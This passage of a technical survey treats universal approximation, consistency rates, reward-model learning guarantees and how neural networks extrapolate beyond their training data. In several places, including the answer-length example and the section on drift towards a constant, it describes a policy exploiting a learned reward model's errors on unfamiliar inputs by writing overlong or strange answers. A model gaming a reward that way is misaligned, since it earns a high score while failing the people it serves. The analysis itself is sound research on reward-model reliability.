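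A weighted error below $\varepsilon$ allows an actual error of nearly $\varepsilon(1+|u|)^\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the permitted error is 2 or more from $|u|=99$ onwards, so a network can follow the sine closely up to that point and be flat at zero beyond it. With $\gamma=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the permitted error is 0.34 at six pages and 1,000 at 99 pages. If the true reward stays between $-1$ and 1, the score at 99 pages can therefore have the wrong sign.

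The earlier bound on regret changes accordingly. With $w(u)=(1+|u|)^\gamma$ and a weighted error below $\varepsilon$, the best input $x^*$ and the network's favourite $\hat x$ satisfy

$$f(x^*)<G(x^*)+\varepsilon w(x^*)\le G(\hat x)+\varepsilon w(x^*)<f(\hat x)+\varepsilon\big(w(x^*)+w(\hat x)\big).$$

With $\gamma=3$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a best length of two pages, this limits regret to 0.37 if the policy picks six pages and to about 1,000 if it picks 99. The guarantee is weakest for the extreme inputs that an unrestricted search might reach.

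*Weighted universal approximation of differentiable maps on infinite-dimensional manifolds* (2026) says its version overcomes the limitation that test data may lie outside the chosen compact set. The theorem does show that a network exists that meets the weighted tolerance on the test data too, but a network fitted to the training data may not be that network.

### Every possible text

Reward models for language don't need an unbounded domain. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, so the number of possible texts is finite. With 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000, there are $100{,}000^{1000}=10^{5000}$ possible texts, if one of the tokens is a blank that pads shorter texts. Once each token has its own vector, the texts are a finite set of points, and every finite set of points is compact.

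The classical theorem therefore covers every text up to the length limit, including gibberish and strings unlike anything in the data. Any reward that depends only on the text meets the theorem's continuity condition, because every function on a finite set of points is continuous. Hornik and colleagues' result that $n$ hidden units can match $n$ points also implies that a network with $10^{5000}$ units can reproduce the reward of every text exactly, though this network would be a lookup table too large to build.

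Reward models are usually transformers, though, which apply the same weights at every position in the text. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, asked whether this limits what a transformer can represent. A transformer alternates attention layers, which mix information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Without information about position, reordering the input tokens only reorders the outputs, so each word would get the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". They add a trainable vector for each position and prove that transformers can then approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. A reward model can take its score from one of the outputs.

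The theorem assumes a fixed text length and a compact domain, and leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that practical transformers include. Two attention heads and four hidden units per block are enough whatever that length is, but the number of blocks has no fixed limit.

The proof first replaces the target with a function that is constant on small cubes. Attention layers then give each token a number that depends on the whole sequence, so that the "I" in "I am happy" gets a different number from the "I" in "I am Bob". Averaging the tokens would not always distinguish sentences, because two different sentences can have the same average. Finally, feed-forward layers turn each number into the required output. With cubes of width $\delta$ and $d$ numbers per token, the construction uses $\delta^{-d}+1$ attention layers, which is ten billion and one for $\delta=0.1$ and $d=10$.

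Yun and colleagues measure closeness by an integral over the whole domain. The points that represent texts are finite in number and so have no volume, which means the theorem as stated allows the network to be wrong on every text. Adjusting the position vectors can fix this. We can surround each text's point with a small ball, making the balls equal in size and non-overlapping, and choose a target function that is constant on each ball. If the total error is small enough, the regions where the network is badly wrong, added up across all the balls, have less volume than a single ball. Some shift, the same for every text, therefore moves each point to a place in its ball where the network is accurate. Adding that shift to the position vectors gives a transformer that is accurate on every text.

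*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) objects that universal approximation theorems concern fixed functions on compact domains, whereas complex systems have open and shifting domains. The objection about compactness fails for text with a length limit, but the essay's further point that the theorems assume a stable target still applies. The correct answer to "Who is the president of South Africa?" changes with elections, so the same prompt and answer can deserve different scores in different years. A function of the text alone cannot reflect this unless the text includes the date.

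Even with a stable target, the data leave almost everything open. The InstructGPT reward data had 33,000 prompts with at most nine ranked answers each, or at most 297,000 texts. Suppose, generously, that each came with an exact verdict of good or bad. The number of ways to assign verdicts to all $10^{5000}$ texts that agree with every one of those labels is at least

$$2^{\,10^{5000}-297{,}000}.$$

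Each of these assignments can be reproduced by some network, and a theorem with a wider domain would not favour any of them either. So for language reward models, the gap lies in learning rather than in the theorem's domain.

Continuity doesn't narrow the choice either, because every assignment of scores to a finite set of texts is continuous, including one that reverses the verdict whenever a comma moves. In the length example, continuity at least prevents the reward from jumping just after one page. To judge an unlabelled text, a learner needs a further assumption about how that text's score relates to the scores of labelled texts, and existence theorems don't provide one.

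## From existence to consistent estimation, 1990 to 2026

The existence proofs assume that the target function is known when the network's weights are chosen. A learner has to choose them from only a sample, usually with errors in it. Statisticians call this task nonparametric regression, which means estimating a function without assuming a formula for it. From 1990, they applied its methods to neural networks.

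In the standard set-up, nature draws inputs $X$ from a fixed distribution $P_X$ and attaches a label $Y$ to each. The target is the regression function $m(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, the average label at input $x$. If people grade answers and their mistakes average out, $m$ is the true reward. A procedure turns $N$ independent examples into an estimate $\hat m_N$, and the usual measure of its error is

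$$\int \big(\hat m_N(x)-m(x)\big)^2\,dP_X(x).$$

The procedure is consistent if the expected value of this error goes to zero as $N$ grows. It is universally consistent if that happens for every distribution of $(X,Y)$ in which $Y^2$ has a finite expected value.

### Letting the network grow with the sample

In *Connectionist nonparametric regression* (1990), Halbert White, a co-author of the 1989 theorem by Hornik and colleagues, showed that the total error of a network fitted to data goes to zero as the sample grows. His result lets the number of hidden units grow slowly with the sample and caps the size of the weights with a limit that also grows. A network of fixed size is not consistent in general, because even its best weights leave some error that no amount of data removes. White kept the growth slow because a network with as many hidden units as examples can pass through every label,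 including the mistaken ones.

Later proofs established universal consistency, some of them for networks with far more weights than examples. One of these covers networks fitted by gradient descent from a suitable random starting point with small enough steps. So theorems also show that, under certain conditions, a procedure eventually finds a good network, in addition to showing that one exists.

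Methods other than neural networks can also be universally consistent. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) credits the statistician Charles Stone with proving in 1977 that universally consistent learning is possible. He used local averages, such as the mean label of the nearest few examples.

### Why no single rate holds for every target

Consistency guarantees that the error will become small as the sample grows, but not how large the sample must be. For a universal class of functions, no sample size can guarantee a small error.

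Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over $[0,1]$ and the labels have no noise. For a given $N$, we can construct a continuous target function by dividing the interval into $100N$ equal cells and placing in each a flat-topped bump that starts and ends at zero. A coin toss decides whether each bump goes up to $+1$ or down to $-1$. The $N$ examples fall into at most $N$ cells, so at least 99% of the cells are empty. On the flat part of an empty cell, a prediction $g$ has a squared error of $(g-1)^2$ or $(g+1)^2$ with equal probability, which averages to $g^2+1$. Averaged over all the coin tosses, the squared error is at least 0.99, minus a small amount for the sloping sides of the bumps. The error must be at least this large for at least one of these targets. Predicting zero everywhere, without looking at the data, would give an error of at most 1.

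The bad target here changes with $N$. *Analysis of the expected L_2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) takes a stronger result from a 1996 textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. For any convergence rate, however slow, there is a single distribution, fixed as the data grow, on which the error falls more slowly.

In the lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, Sutherland (2025) describes the same obstacle for classification. A universal class can separate any two disjoint compact sets, so it can reproduce every possible labelling of every finite set of points. A class that flexible cannot be PAC-learned, because PAC learning requires one sample size that works for all distributions. A learner can instead split the class into a sequence of growing classes and move up the sequence as data arrive.

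### Barron's rates

Getting a rate requires restricting the targets, traditionally to smooth functions. For functions of $d$ inputs with $p$ well-behaved derivatives, Stone showed in 1982 that the best worst-case rate for the squared error is $N^{-2p/(2p+d)}$. With $p=1$ and $d=10$ the exponent is 1/6, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. With $d=100$ it takes about two million billion times as much. This is the curse of dimensionality, and it also applies to networks on the same class of functions. McCaffrey and Gallant's *Convergence Rates for Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Networks* derived rates for networks by embedding Fourier series in them, but the dimension remained in the exponent.

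Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, changed the restriction. He wrote the target as a combination of waves, with $\hat f(\omega)$ the amount of the wave of frequency $\omega$, and defined

$$C_f=\int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega.$$

The constant is large if the function contains much fast oscillation. For a single wave $\cos(\omega\cdot x)$ it equals $|\omega|$. Barron proved that for every target with finite $C_f$, every probability measure $\mu$ on a ball of radius $r$ and every $n$, some network with $n$ S-shaped hidden units satisfies

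$$\int (f-f_n)^2\,d\mu\le\frac{(2rC_f)^2}{n}.$$

The proof works by choosing the units at random. If $C_f$ is finite, $f$ minus a constant can be written as the average of infinitely many units, each no larger than $B=2rC_f$. The mean of $n$ units drawn independently from the right distribution has a variance of at most $B^2/n$ at any one input, so its expected squared error under $\mu$ is also at most $B^2/n$. At least one draw must therefore have a squared error under $\mu$ of at most $B^2/n$.

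The input dimension $d$ does not appear in the exponent of the network's bound. Barron also showed that if one fixes $n$ functions in advance and adjusts only their coefficients, as with polynomials, the worst-case squared error over the same class cannot fall faster than $n^{-2/d}$. With 20 inputs, reducing this lower bound tenfold takes ten billion times as many terms, while reducing the network's bound tenfold takes only ten times as many units.

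Barron acknowledges that $C_f$ can itself grow exponentially with the dimension, in which case the bound still suffers from the curse of dimensionality. He also knew of no algorithm that provably finds accurate weights in time polynomial in the number of inputs. The prospects for finding one have not obviously improved since then, as minimising the squared error is NP-hard in general even for a single ReLU unit, which Sutherland notes.

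Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, added the cost of having finite data. The total squared error of a fitted network is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C_f^2}{n}+\frac{nd}{N}\log N.$$

The approximation error is the distance from the target to the best network with $n$ units, and it shrinks as the network grows. The estimation error comes from having to find that network from a finite sample, and it rises with the number of weights. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at $n=C_f\sqrt{N/(d\log N)}$, where it is of order $C_f\sqrt{(d/N)\log N}$.

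For an illustration, set the unspecified constants to 1 and take $C_f=10$, ten inputs and a million examples.

| Hidden units | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 1.19 |
| 850 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 8,500 | 0.01 | 1.17 | 1.19 |

A universal approximation theorem concerns only the second column. Halving the total at the best size takes a little over four times as much data, whatever the dimension. Choosing the size doesn't require knowing $C_f$, because Barron proved a bound of the same order for a procedure that picks $n$ from the data by adding a penalty for complexity. But his procedure minimises the penalised error exactly, so the problem of computation remains.

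### Accuracy under the data distribution

All these errors are averages over $P_X$, the distribution that produced the training inputs. Barron's 1994 bound applies to new inputs drawn from $P_X$.

Inputs outside the support contribute nothing to such an average. In the answer-length example of the 1885–1993 section, suppose that lengths are spread evenly between zero and one page. If we alter any consistent procedure so that it gives a score of one million to every answer longer than a page, it is still consistent and converges at the same rate. But its scores would be badly wrong for a policy that may write six pages.

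Rare inputs inside the support cause a milder version of the same problem. *Minimax Rate Optimal Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression* (2019) gives an example in which inputs fall between $-1$ and 0 with probability $1-1/m$, and between $m$ and $m+1$ with probability $1/m$. The target is 0 on the first interval and either $m$ everywhere or $-m$ everywhere on the second. With probability $(1-1/m)^N$, none of the $N$ examples lands on the second interval. The learner then cannot tell which sign is right, and its squared error averaged over the two targets is at least $m^2\times 1/m=m$. With a thousand examples and $m=1000$, this case alone makes the expected squared error at least 367 for one of the targets, and raising $m$ increases that bound without limit. A consistent learner's error still goes to zero for each fixed target as the sample grows, but it can be very large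 at any given sample size.

When a policy will maximise a learned reward, a bound on the largest error is preferable. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, prove one for Lipschitz targets, which are functions whose slope never exceeds a known limit. Their procedure splits the sample into a small part and a much larger one. For each input in the small part, it averages the labels of nearby inputs in the large part, which cancels most of the noise. For a new input, it computes the highest and lowest values that these averages and the slope limit allow, and returns the midpoint. The averaging is essential because a function that passes exactly through noisy labels has a largest error at least as big as the largest noise term, which grows without limit as the sample grows if the noise is normally distributed.

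A ReLU network can compute the formula exactly on a cube of inputs. Its weights are taken directly from the data, so there is no training step that could fail.

For this guarantee, however, Hong and colleagues assume that the data distribution's support is the whole input space and that every ball of radius $r$ has probability at least $ar^s$ for some constants $a$ and $s$. For inputs spread evenly over a cube, $s$ is the dimension. Achieving an error of order $\varepsilon$ then takes about $\varepsilon^{-(s+2)}$ examples, so in ten dimensions, halving the largest error takes about 4,096 times as many examples. Applying the theorem to a policy that writes answers of up to six pages would require grades for answers of every length up to six pages.

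### A guarantee for deep reward models

Reward models learn from comparisons rather than grades. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove a bound for this case in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, which they describe as the first nonparametric analysis of deep reward modelling.

In their setting, a prompt $s$ consists of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and is drawn from a distribution $\rho$. Every prompt has the same finite set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible answers. People compare pairs of answers, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or one of several related models. The true reward is bounded, and for each answer it varies smoothly with the prompt, with smoothness $\beta$. The rewards of all the answers to a prompt sum to zero, which removes the arbitrary constant.

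Luo and colleagues then take the ReLU network that maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices, with a width that doesn't depend on $N$ and a depth that grows roughly as $\sqrt N$ when $d$ is much larger than $\beta$. With high probability its squared error is at most of the order of

$$(\log N)^2\,N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

plus a term of order $1/\sqrt N$. The exponent is half of Stone's. For $\beta=1$ and $d=10$ it is 1/12, so halving the main term takes about 4,096 times as many comparisons, even ignoring the logarithms. This is an upper bound, and a real reward model may well do better.

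The squared error here is a sum over all the answers in $\mathcal{A}$, averaged over prompts from $\rho$. That choice of error is what lets an average control regret. Write $e(s,a)$ for the model's error on answer $a$. If $a^*$ is the best answer and $\hat a$ the one that the model scores highest, the true reward lost on prompt $s$ is at most

$$|e(s,a^*)|+|e(s,\hat a)|\le\sqrt{2\textstyle\sum_a e(s,a)^2}.$$

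Averaging over prompts bounds the regret by $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the squared error. An overrated answer cannot hide, because its error counts in full however seldom anyone would have written it. (For small errors this short argument gives a tighter bound than the cube root that Luo and colleagues state for the general case.)

The paper focuses on clear preferences, for which the bound improves because a model can be somewhat wrong about every score and still choose correctly if the gaps are wide. It assumes that for most prompts the best answer beats each rival with a probability well above one half, and a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 measures how rare near-ties are. The regret is then at most of the order of the squared error to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$, which approaches 1 as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

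Luo and colleagues replace an assumption about extrapolation with a condition on the comparisons, which is that no answer or group of answers may be nearly cut off from comparison with the rest. They measure this by $\kappa_\Lambda$, a lower limit on how well the comparisons connect the answers, and the error bound is proportional to $1/\kappa_\Lambda$. Suppose there are three answers. If people compare each pair equally often, $\kappa_\Lambda$ is 1. If the third answer takes part in only 2% of the comparisons, split evenly between the other two, $\kappa_\Lambda$ is 0.03 and the bound is 33 times as large. If nobody compares the third answer with anything, $\kappa_\Lambda$ is zero and there is no bound.

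This condition becomes very demanding as the number of answers grows. The measure cannot exceed $2/(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$, even if people compare all pairs equally often, and the main term also contains a factor of $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}$. Together they multiply the main term by about 0.7 with two answers and by at least 15,800 with a thousand. With the $10^{5000}$ texts that a language model could write, the bound is too large to guarantee anything. The theorem suits a policy that chooses from a short, fixed list of answers much better than one that writes its own.

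The guarantee also holds only for prompts from $\rho$, and it assumes that training finds the likelihood-maximising network. Luo and colleagues do not analyse optimisation, but they did train networks in their experiments, using 16,384 simulated comparisons between two answers, with prompts of ten numbers. As the networks became wider and deeper, regret first fell and later rose, as the trade-off between approximation and estimation predicts, and a broad range of sizes performed close to the best. Regret also rose when they replaced the choice probabilities of 10% to 80% of the pairs with values near one half. The test prompts came from the same uniform distribution as the training prompts, so the experiments do not show how the networks perform on prompts from other distributions.

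### Two rewards with the same data

A short proof shows that neither a better procedure nor a much larger sample can remove the need for data near the inputs a policy will reach.

Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be two possible true rewards that agree everywhere on the support of the data but differ by $2\Delta$ at some point $x_0$ outside it. With probability 1, every training input lies in the support, so each label has the same distribution under both rewards. The same is true of comparisons, since the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the rewards of the two answers. The whole dataset therefore has the same distribution whichever reward is the true one.

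Let $T$ be the estimate of the reward at $x_0$ that some procedure computes from the data. $T$ too has the same law in both cases, so we can take both expectations under it. By the triangle inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}|T-r_0(x_0)|+\mathbb{E}|T-r_1(x_0)|\;\ge\;|r_0(x_0)-r_1(x_0)|=2\Delta.$$

At least one of the two expected errors is $\Delta$ or more. Guessing the midpoint gives the smallest worst-case error, because it is wrong by exactly $\Delta$ in both cases.

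The argument holds for any sample size, architecture or training algorithm, including randomized algorithms. It also holds if the reward must be continuous. The support is closed, so $x_0$ lies a positive distance from it, and one can add a continuous bump of any height at $x_0$ without changing the reward on the support. $\Delta$ can therefore be arbitrarily large.

In the length example, the ten-piece network and its eleven-unit variant can serve as $r_0$ and $r_1$. They agree on $[0,1]$, but at six pages they equal 13.5 and $-2$. Any procedure that uses only answers of up to one page therefore has an expected error of at least 7.75 at six pages under at least one of them.

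The proof shows that no procedure can be right about both rewards, though a procedure may still be right about the one that happens to be true. A learner that extrapolates well must therefore in effect be choosing one of them, and that choice is well founded only if something other than the data supports it.

### What smoothness assumptions buy

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, write that extrapolation is impossible without additional assumptions. They distinguish several kinds. One can assume that a formula, such as a straight line, holds over the whole space, and fit its coefficients where there are data. One can assume that a property, such as periodicity or a limit on the slope, still holds beyond the data. Or one can rely on a known mechanism, as when engineers measure gravity in a laboratory and use it to plan a rocket launch.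 Many methods make such assumptions implicitly. For example, ensembles of decision trees extrapolate as a constant beyond the data.

Their own proposal is that the function behaves no more extremely outside the support than inside it. They choose an order $q$ and assume that in every direction the $q$-th derivative stays, over the whole space, within the range it takes on the support. Taylor's theorem turns this into bounds. For $q=2$ and one input,

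$$f(x)=f(x_0)+f'(x_0)(x-x_0)+\tfrac12 f''(\xi)(x-x_0)^2$$

for some $\xi$ between $x_0$ and $x$. If $x_0$ is in the support, the only unknown is $f''(\xi)$, and replacing it with its smallest and largest permitted values gives a lower and an upper bound on $f(x)$. Every $x_0$ in the support supplies such a pair, and one keeps the tightest. On the support the two bounds coincide with the function, and outside it they generally widen with distance. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that on a compact domain functions meeting the assumption come arbitrarily close to each bound, so no tighter bounds would be valid, and that one can estimate the bounds consistently from data.

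Return to answers of up to one page. The true reward is $4x-x^2$, so its value at $x=1$ is 3 and its slope there is 2. Take both as known. Gallant and White (1992), in *On Learning the Derivatives of an Unknown Mapping With Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that a network can learn derivatives as well as values, so this isn't an unreasonable thing to know. Suppose also that the curvature, meaning the size of the second derivative, is at most $M$ everywhere. Then for every length beyond one page

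$$3+2(x-1)-\tfrac M2(x-1)^2\;\le\; r(x)\;\le\; 3+2(x-1)+\tfrac M2(x-1)^2.$$

With the correct value $M=2$, the reward at six pages lies between $13-25=-12$ and $13+25=38$. This range doesn't show whether a six-page answer is good or bad, but a cautious policy can still maximise the lower bound instead of a best guess. The lower bound peaks at $x-1=2/M=1$, so the policy writes two pages. This guarantees a reward of at least 4, and the actual reward is 4, the highest possible.

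If one wrongly assumes that $M=1$, the peak moves to three pages. The lower bound there is 5, but the true reward is 3.

| Assumed limit on curvature | Range at six pages | Length chosen | Reward promised | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 to 18 | 6 | 8 | −12 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 25.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 (correct) | −12 to 38 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | −37 to 63 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.75 |

The policy loses a little reward if the limit is too high, but it still receives at least the amount given by the bound. If the limit is too low, the policy can lose a great deal of reward, and the bound rises as the outcome gets worse.

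The choice of $q$ matters as much as the choice of number. On $[0,1]$ the second derivative of the true reward is $-2$ throughout. With $q=2$, Pfister and Bühlmann's assumption therefore requires it to be $-2$ everywhere, so the bounds coincide and the reward at six pages is exactly $-12$. With $q=1$ the assumption concerns the slope, which falls from 4 to 2 on $[0,1]$. If the slope stayed in that range, a six-page answer would be worth between 13 and 23, and the cautious policy would write six pages. The same data and the same principle thus make the longest answer the worst on offer with $q=2$ and the best with $q=1$.

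More data on short answers can rule out some false limits on curvature, but it can't confirm that a limit holds for longer answers. In this example, exact grades up to one page would reveal a curvature of 2 and so show that the limits of 0.4 and 1 are too low. But suppose the true reward were $4x-x^2$ up to one page and then turned down three times as sharply, following $3+2(x-1)-3(x-1)^2$. (One can smooth the join.) The grades would be the same and still consistent with a limit of 2, but the policy that wrote two pages would receive 2 instead of the promised 4.

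For text, distance must also be defined. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 10 and that distance is the number of words changed, inserted or deleted. Inserting the word "not" can make a correct answer wrong and lower its score from 10 to 0, so a valid limit on the slope has to allow a change of 10 points per edit. Under that limit, a text one word away from a graded one could have any score on the scale. A useful limit would need a measure of distance that puts the correct and incorrect answers far apart, and constructing one requires already knowing a good deal about the reward.

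## What trained networks do outside their data, 1992 to 2026

A trained network gives an output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its data. Training therefore always produces one of the many continuations that a universal approximation theorem allows, and experiments can show which one.

Haley and Soloway ran early tests of this kind in 1992, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) cite in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* as evidence that plain feedforward networks fail to extrapolate even simple polynomials. In *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, Barnard and Wessels (1992) discussed a diagnosis application in which other researchers had found networks behaving oddly, and blamed a mismatch between task and technique rather than the networks themselves. In *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Browne (2002) trained networks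 to output the number they were given and found that the encoding of the inputs markedly affected extrapolation.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Xu and colleagues worked out the general pattern for ReLU networks. Along any ray from the origin, such a network is a straight line beyond its last bend, but that alone doesn't tell us how far from the data the last bend lies. Their theorem gives a rate for networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on the squared error. For each direction $v$ there is a slope $\beta_v$ such that, for any $h>0$,

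$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right|<\varepsilon$$

once the distance $t$ along the ray is of order $1/\varepsilon$. The slope depends on the direction and on the training data.

The proof assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a suitable size and learns in infinitesimal steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts a new input's label from its similarity to each training input. Real networks are finite, so Xu and colleagues also trained networks of various depths and widths, with various learning rates and batch sizes. They fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, and $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was always above 0.99. The predictions became nearly linear almost at the edge of the training data.

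Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) observed in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that small ReLU networks typically continued the local trend at the edge of their data. In the answer-length example, training would therefore probably produce something close to the ten-piece network, which led the policy to write six-page answers, rather than the variant whose predicted reward fell after one page. If the true reward had kept rising with length, the ten-piece network would have been right.

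ReLU networks can therefore extrapolate only targets that are nearly linear along rays. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the networks failed on quadratics, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They did well on linear targets and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

Even when the target is linear, extrapolation depends on which directions the data cover. Xu and colleagues prove that the trained network converges to the true linear function everywhere, as the sample grows, if the support of the data contains a connected set that every ray from the origin meets. Data that fill a cube around the origin meet this condition, but data in which one input is always positive or never changes do not. If the examples are chosen carefully, $2d$ are enough for $d$ inputs, with one along each of $d$ perpendicular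 directions and one along each opposite direction. The opposite directions matter because a ReLU unit without a threshold outputs zero for half of all directions, so examples on one side don't adjust the units that are active only on the other. Ordinary linear regression has no such units and needs only $d$ examples. In the experiments, the error was much larger when the data left out some directions. Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious correlations. If every camel in an image collection stands in a desert, the data lack the combinations of features that would separate camels from deserts.

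A network's activation affects what it can extrapolate. Networks with one hidden layer and the activation $x^2$ extrapolated quadratic targets well, but deeper networks with the same activation did not, because their outputs are polynomials of higher degree. By the theorem of Leshno and colleagues, networks with this activation and one hidden layer aren't universal approximators. This restriction helps in the length example because every such network computes a quadratic, and the exact rewards of answers of three different lengths determine a quadratic everywhere. The less expressive class extrapolates better here only because someone chose it knowing the shape of the reward.

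The same approach works on harder problems, such as finding the shortest path through a road network. This involves adding distances and taking the smallest total at each junction. If the designer builds the minimum into the architecture, the trained part only has to learn the additions, which are linear. Xu and colleagues found that graph neural networks built this way could handle graphs larger than those in training.

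### Growing confidence, bounded outputs

In a classifier, the same straight lines lead to overconfidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that along almost every ray, the network's confidence in some class tends to 100%. Their result covers networks that give each class a score and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two classes is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Far enough along a ray, every score is a straight line, so the differences between scores grow in proportion to distance. If one class gains 0.5 on the other per unit of distance, its lead grows from 5 to 10 between distances 10 and 20, and the network's confidence rises from about 99.3% to 99.995%.

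The result from Hein and colleagues requires that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes in any linear region, a condition they consider very weak. The calculation also applies to preferences, because the Bradley-Terry model likewise applies the logistic function to a difference between scores. If a reward model's scores for two answers diverged linearly, its predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one would approach 1, even if the training data contained no comparisons near those answers.

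Other designs avoid high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues show that networks whose units respond only near training points give almost equal probabilities to all classes far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that dominates the original ones far from the data.

Layer normalisation, the rescaling step in practical transformers, also changes the pattern. Doubling a large input roughly doubles every number in the first layer, and normalisation cancels the doubling. Ziomek and colleagues prove that one such step keeps the output of an infinitely wide, fully connected network bounded over all inputs, on average over its random starting weights. Without the step, some training sets make the output grow without limit. The bound depends on how the network is trained, since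 even with layer normalisation there are weights that minimise the training loss and produce arbitrarily large outputs. In small tests, the outputs of networks with layer normalisation levelled off a short way beyond the training data. A bounded output can still be badly wrong. In the length example, a network that levelled off at its one-page score of 3 would overrate a six-page answer, which is worth $-12$, by 15 points.

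### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern with images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards the constant output that minimises the training loss. For squared error this is the average label, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each class in the training data. They measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the model did so, the closer the predictions usually came to the constant. They observed this on eight datasets, only one of which was text, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers.

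Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the sizes of the numbers inside the network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, which training aligns with patterns in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these weights less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mainly from the thresholds, which don't depend on the input and, in a trained network, add up to something close to the best constant prediction.

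One of their experiments uses a learned reward. A network is given a picture and predicts the reward for naming each of ten classes or for abstaining. The reward is 1 for a correct class, $-4$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Averaged over the training data, the reward for naming any particular class is $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$. As the pictures got noisier, the predictions drifted towards $-3.5$ for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a policy that followed them abstained more often, whereas an ordinary classifier almost never abstained.

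Kang and colleagues did not test reward models trained on comparisons, for which the drift toward a constant would be less reassuring. Every constant score has the same Bradley-Terry loss, so the loss doesn't determine how unfamiliar answers would score relative to familiar ones. If they drift to a middling score, they will rank below good familiar answers but above bad ones. A policy whose usual answers to a hard prompt all score badly could then raise its score by writing something strange.

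Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered pictures of digits to mislead a classifier, its outputs moved further from the constant. The altered pictures produced larger signals inside the network, perhaps because the search for misleading changes had aligned the pictures with the weights. Speckled noise in pictures of faces also moved the outputs of an age-estimating network away from the constant, toward higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

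The straight lines and the drift can occur in the same network. If a ReLU network has no thresholds, multiplying its input by 1,000 multiplies its output by 1,000, so an unfamiliar input of length 1 that produces an output of 0.01 would produce 10 if stretched a thousandfold. Kang and colleagues' theory limits inputs to length 1, whereas the theorems of Xu and Hein cover inputs that move outwards along a ray without limit. We should therefore expect straight lines when a numerical input goes far beyond its training range and nothing in the network rescales it. The drift is more likely with new kinds of picture or text of ordinary magnitude. Language reward models are closer to the second case, because each token has a fixed vector and transformers normalise their layers. But training a policy involves searching for answers with high scores, and the misleading digits show that inputs found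 by searching for a particular effect on the network can be exceptions to the drift.

### Does every new input require extrapolation?

Engineers who optimise a learned function need to know where they can trust it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) credits Courrieu (1994) with first using the convex hull of the training inputs to define this region for neural networks. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the inputs. Many authors call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation.

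Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in high dimensions almost every new input falls outside the convex hull of the training data. If points are spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to be inside the hull only when the sample exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$ points, which is about 11 trillion at $d=100$. Generating the data from fewer variables doesn't help if the data lie on a curved shape, because even a curve can wind through all 100 dimensions, which makes its hull 100-dimensional.

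Test pictures can also fall outside the hull of the training pictures when a trained network's features replace pixels. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and randomly selected some of its 512 features. With ten features, 90% of ImageNet test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 features the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Image classifiers still do well on test pictures, so being outside the hull cannot by itself mean that a network will fail. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that in high dimensions generalisation requires leaving the hull even when test and training data come from the same distribution.

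The hull and the support are different sets, however. In the ball example, the support is the whole ball, so a new point from the same distribution is always inside the support but almost always outside the hull of a million earlier points. Conversely, if the training answers are either under one page or between five and six pages long, a three-page answer is inside the hull but outside the support. The two-point proof applies outside the support, so it covers a three-page answer even though that length is an average of lengths in the data.

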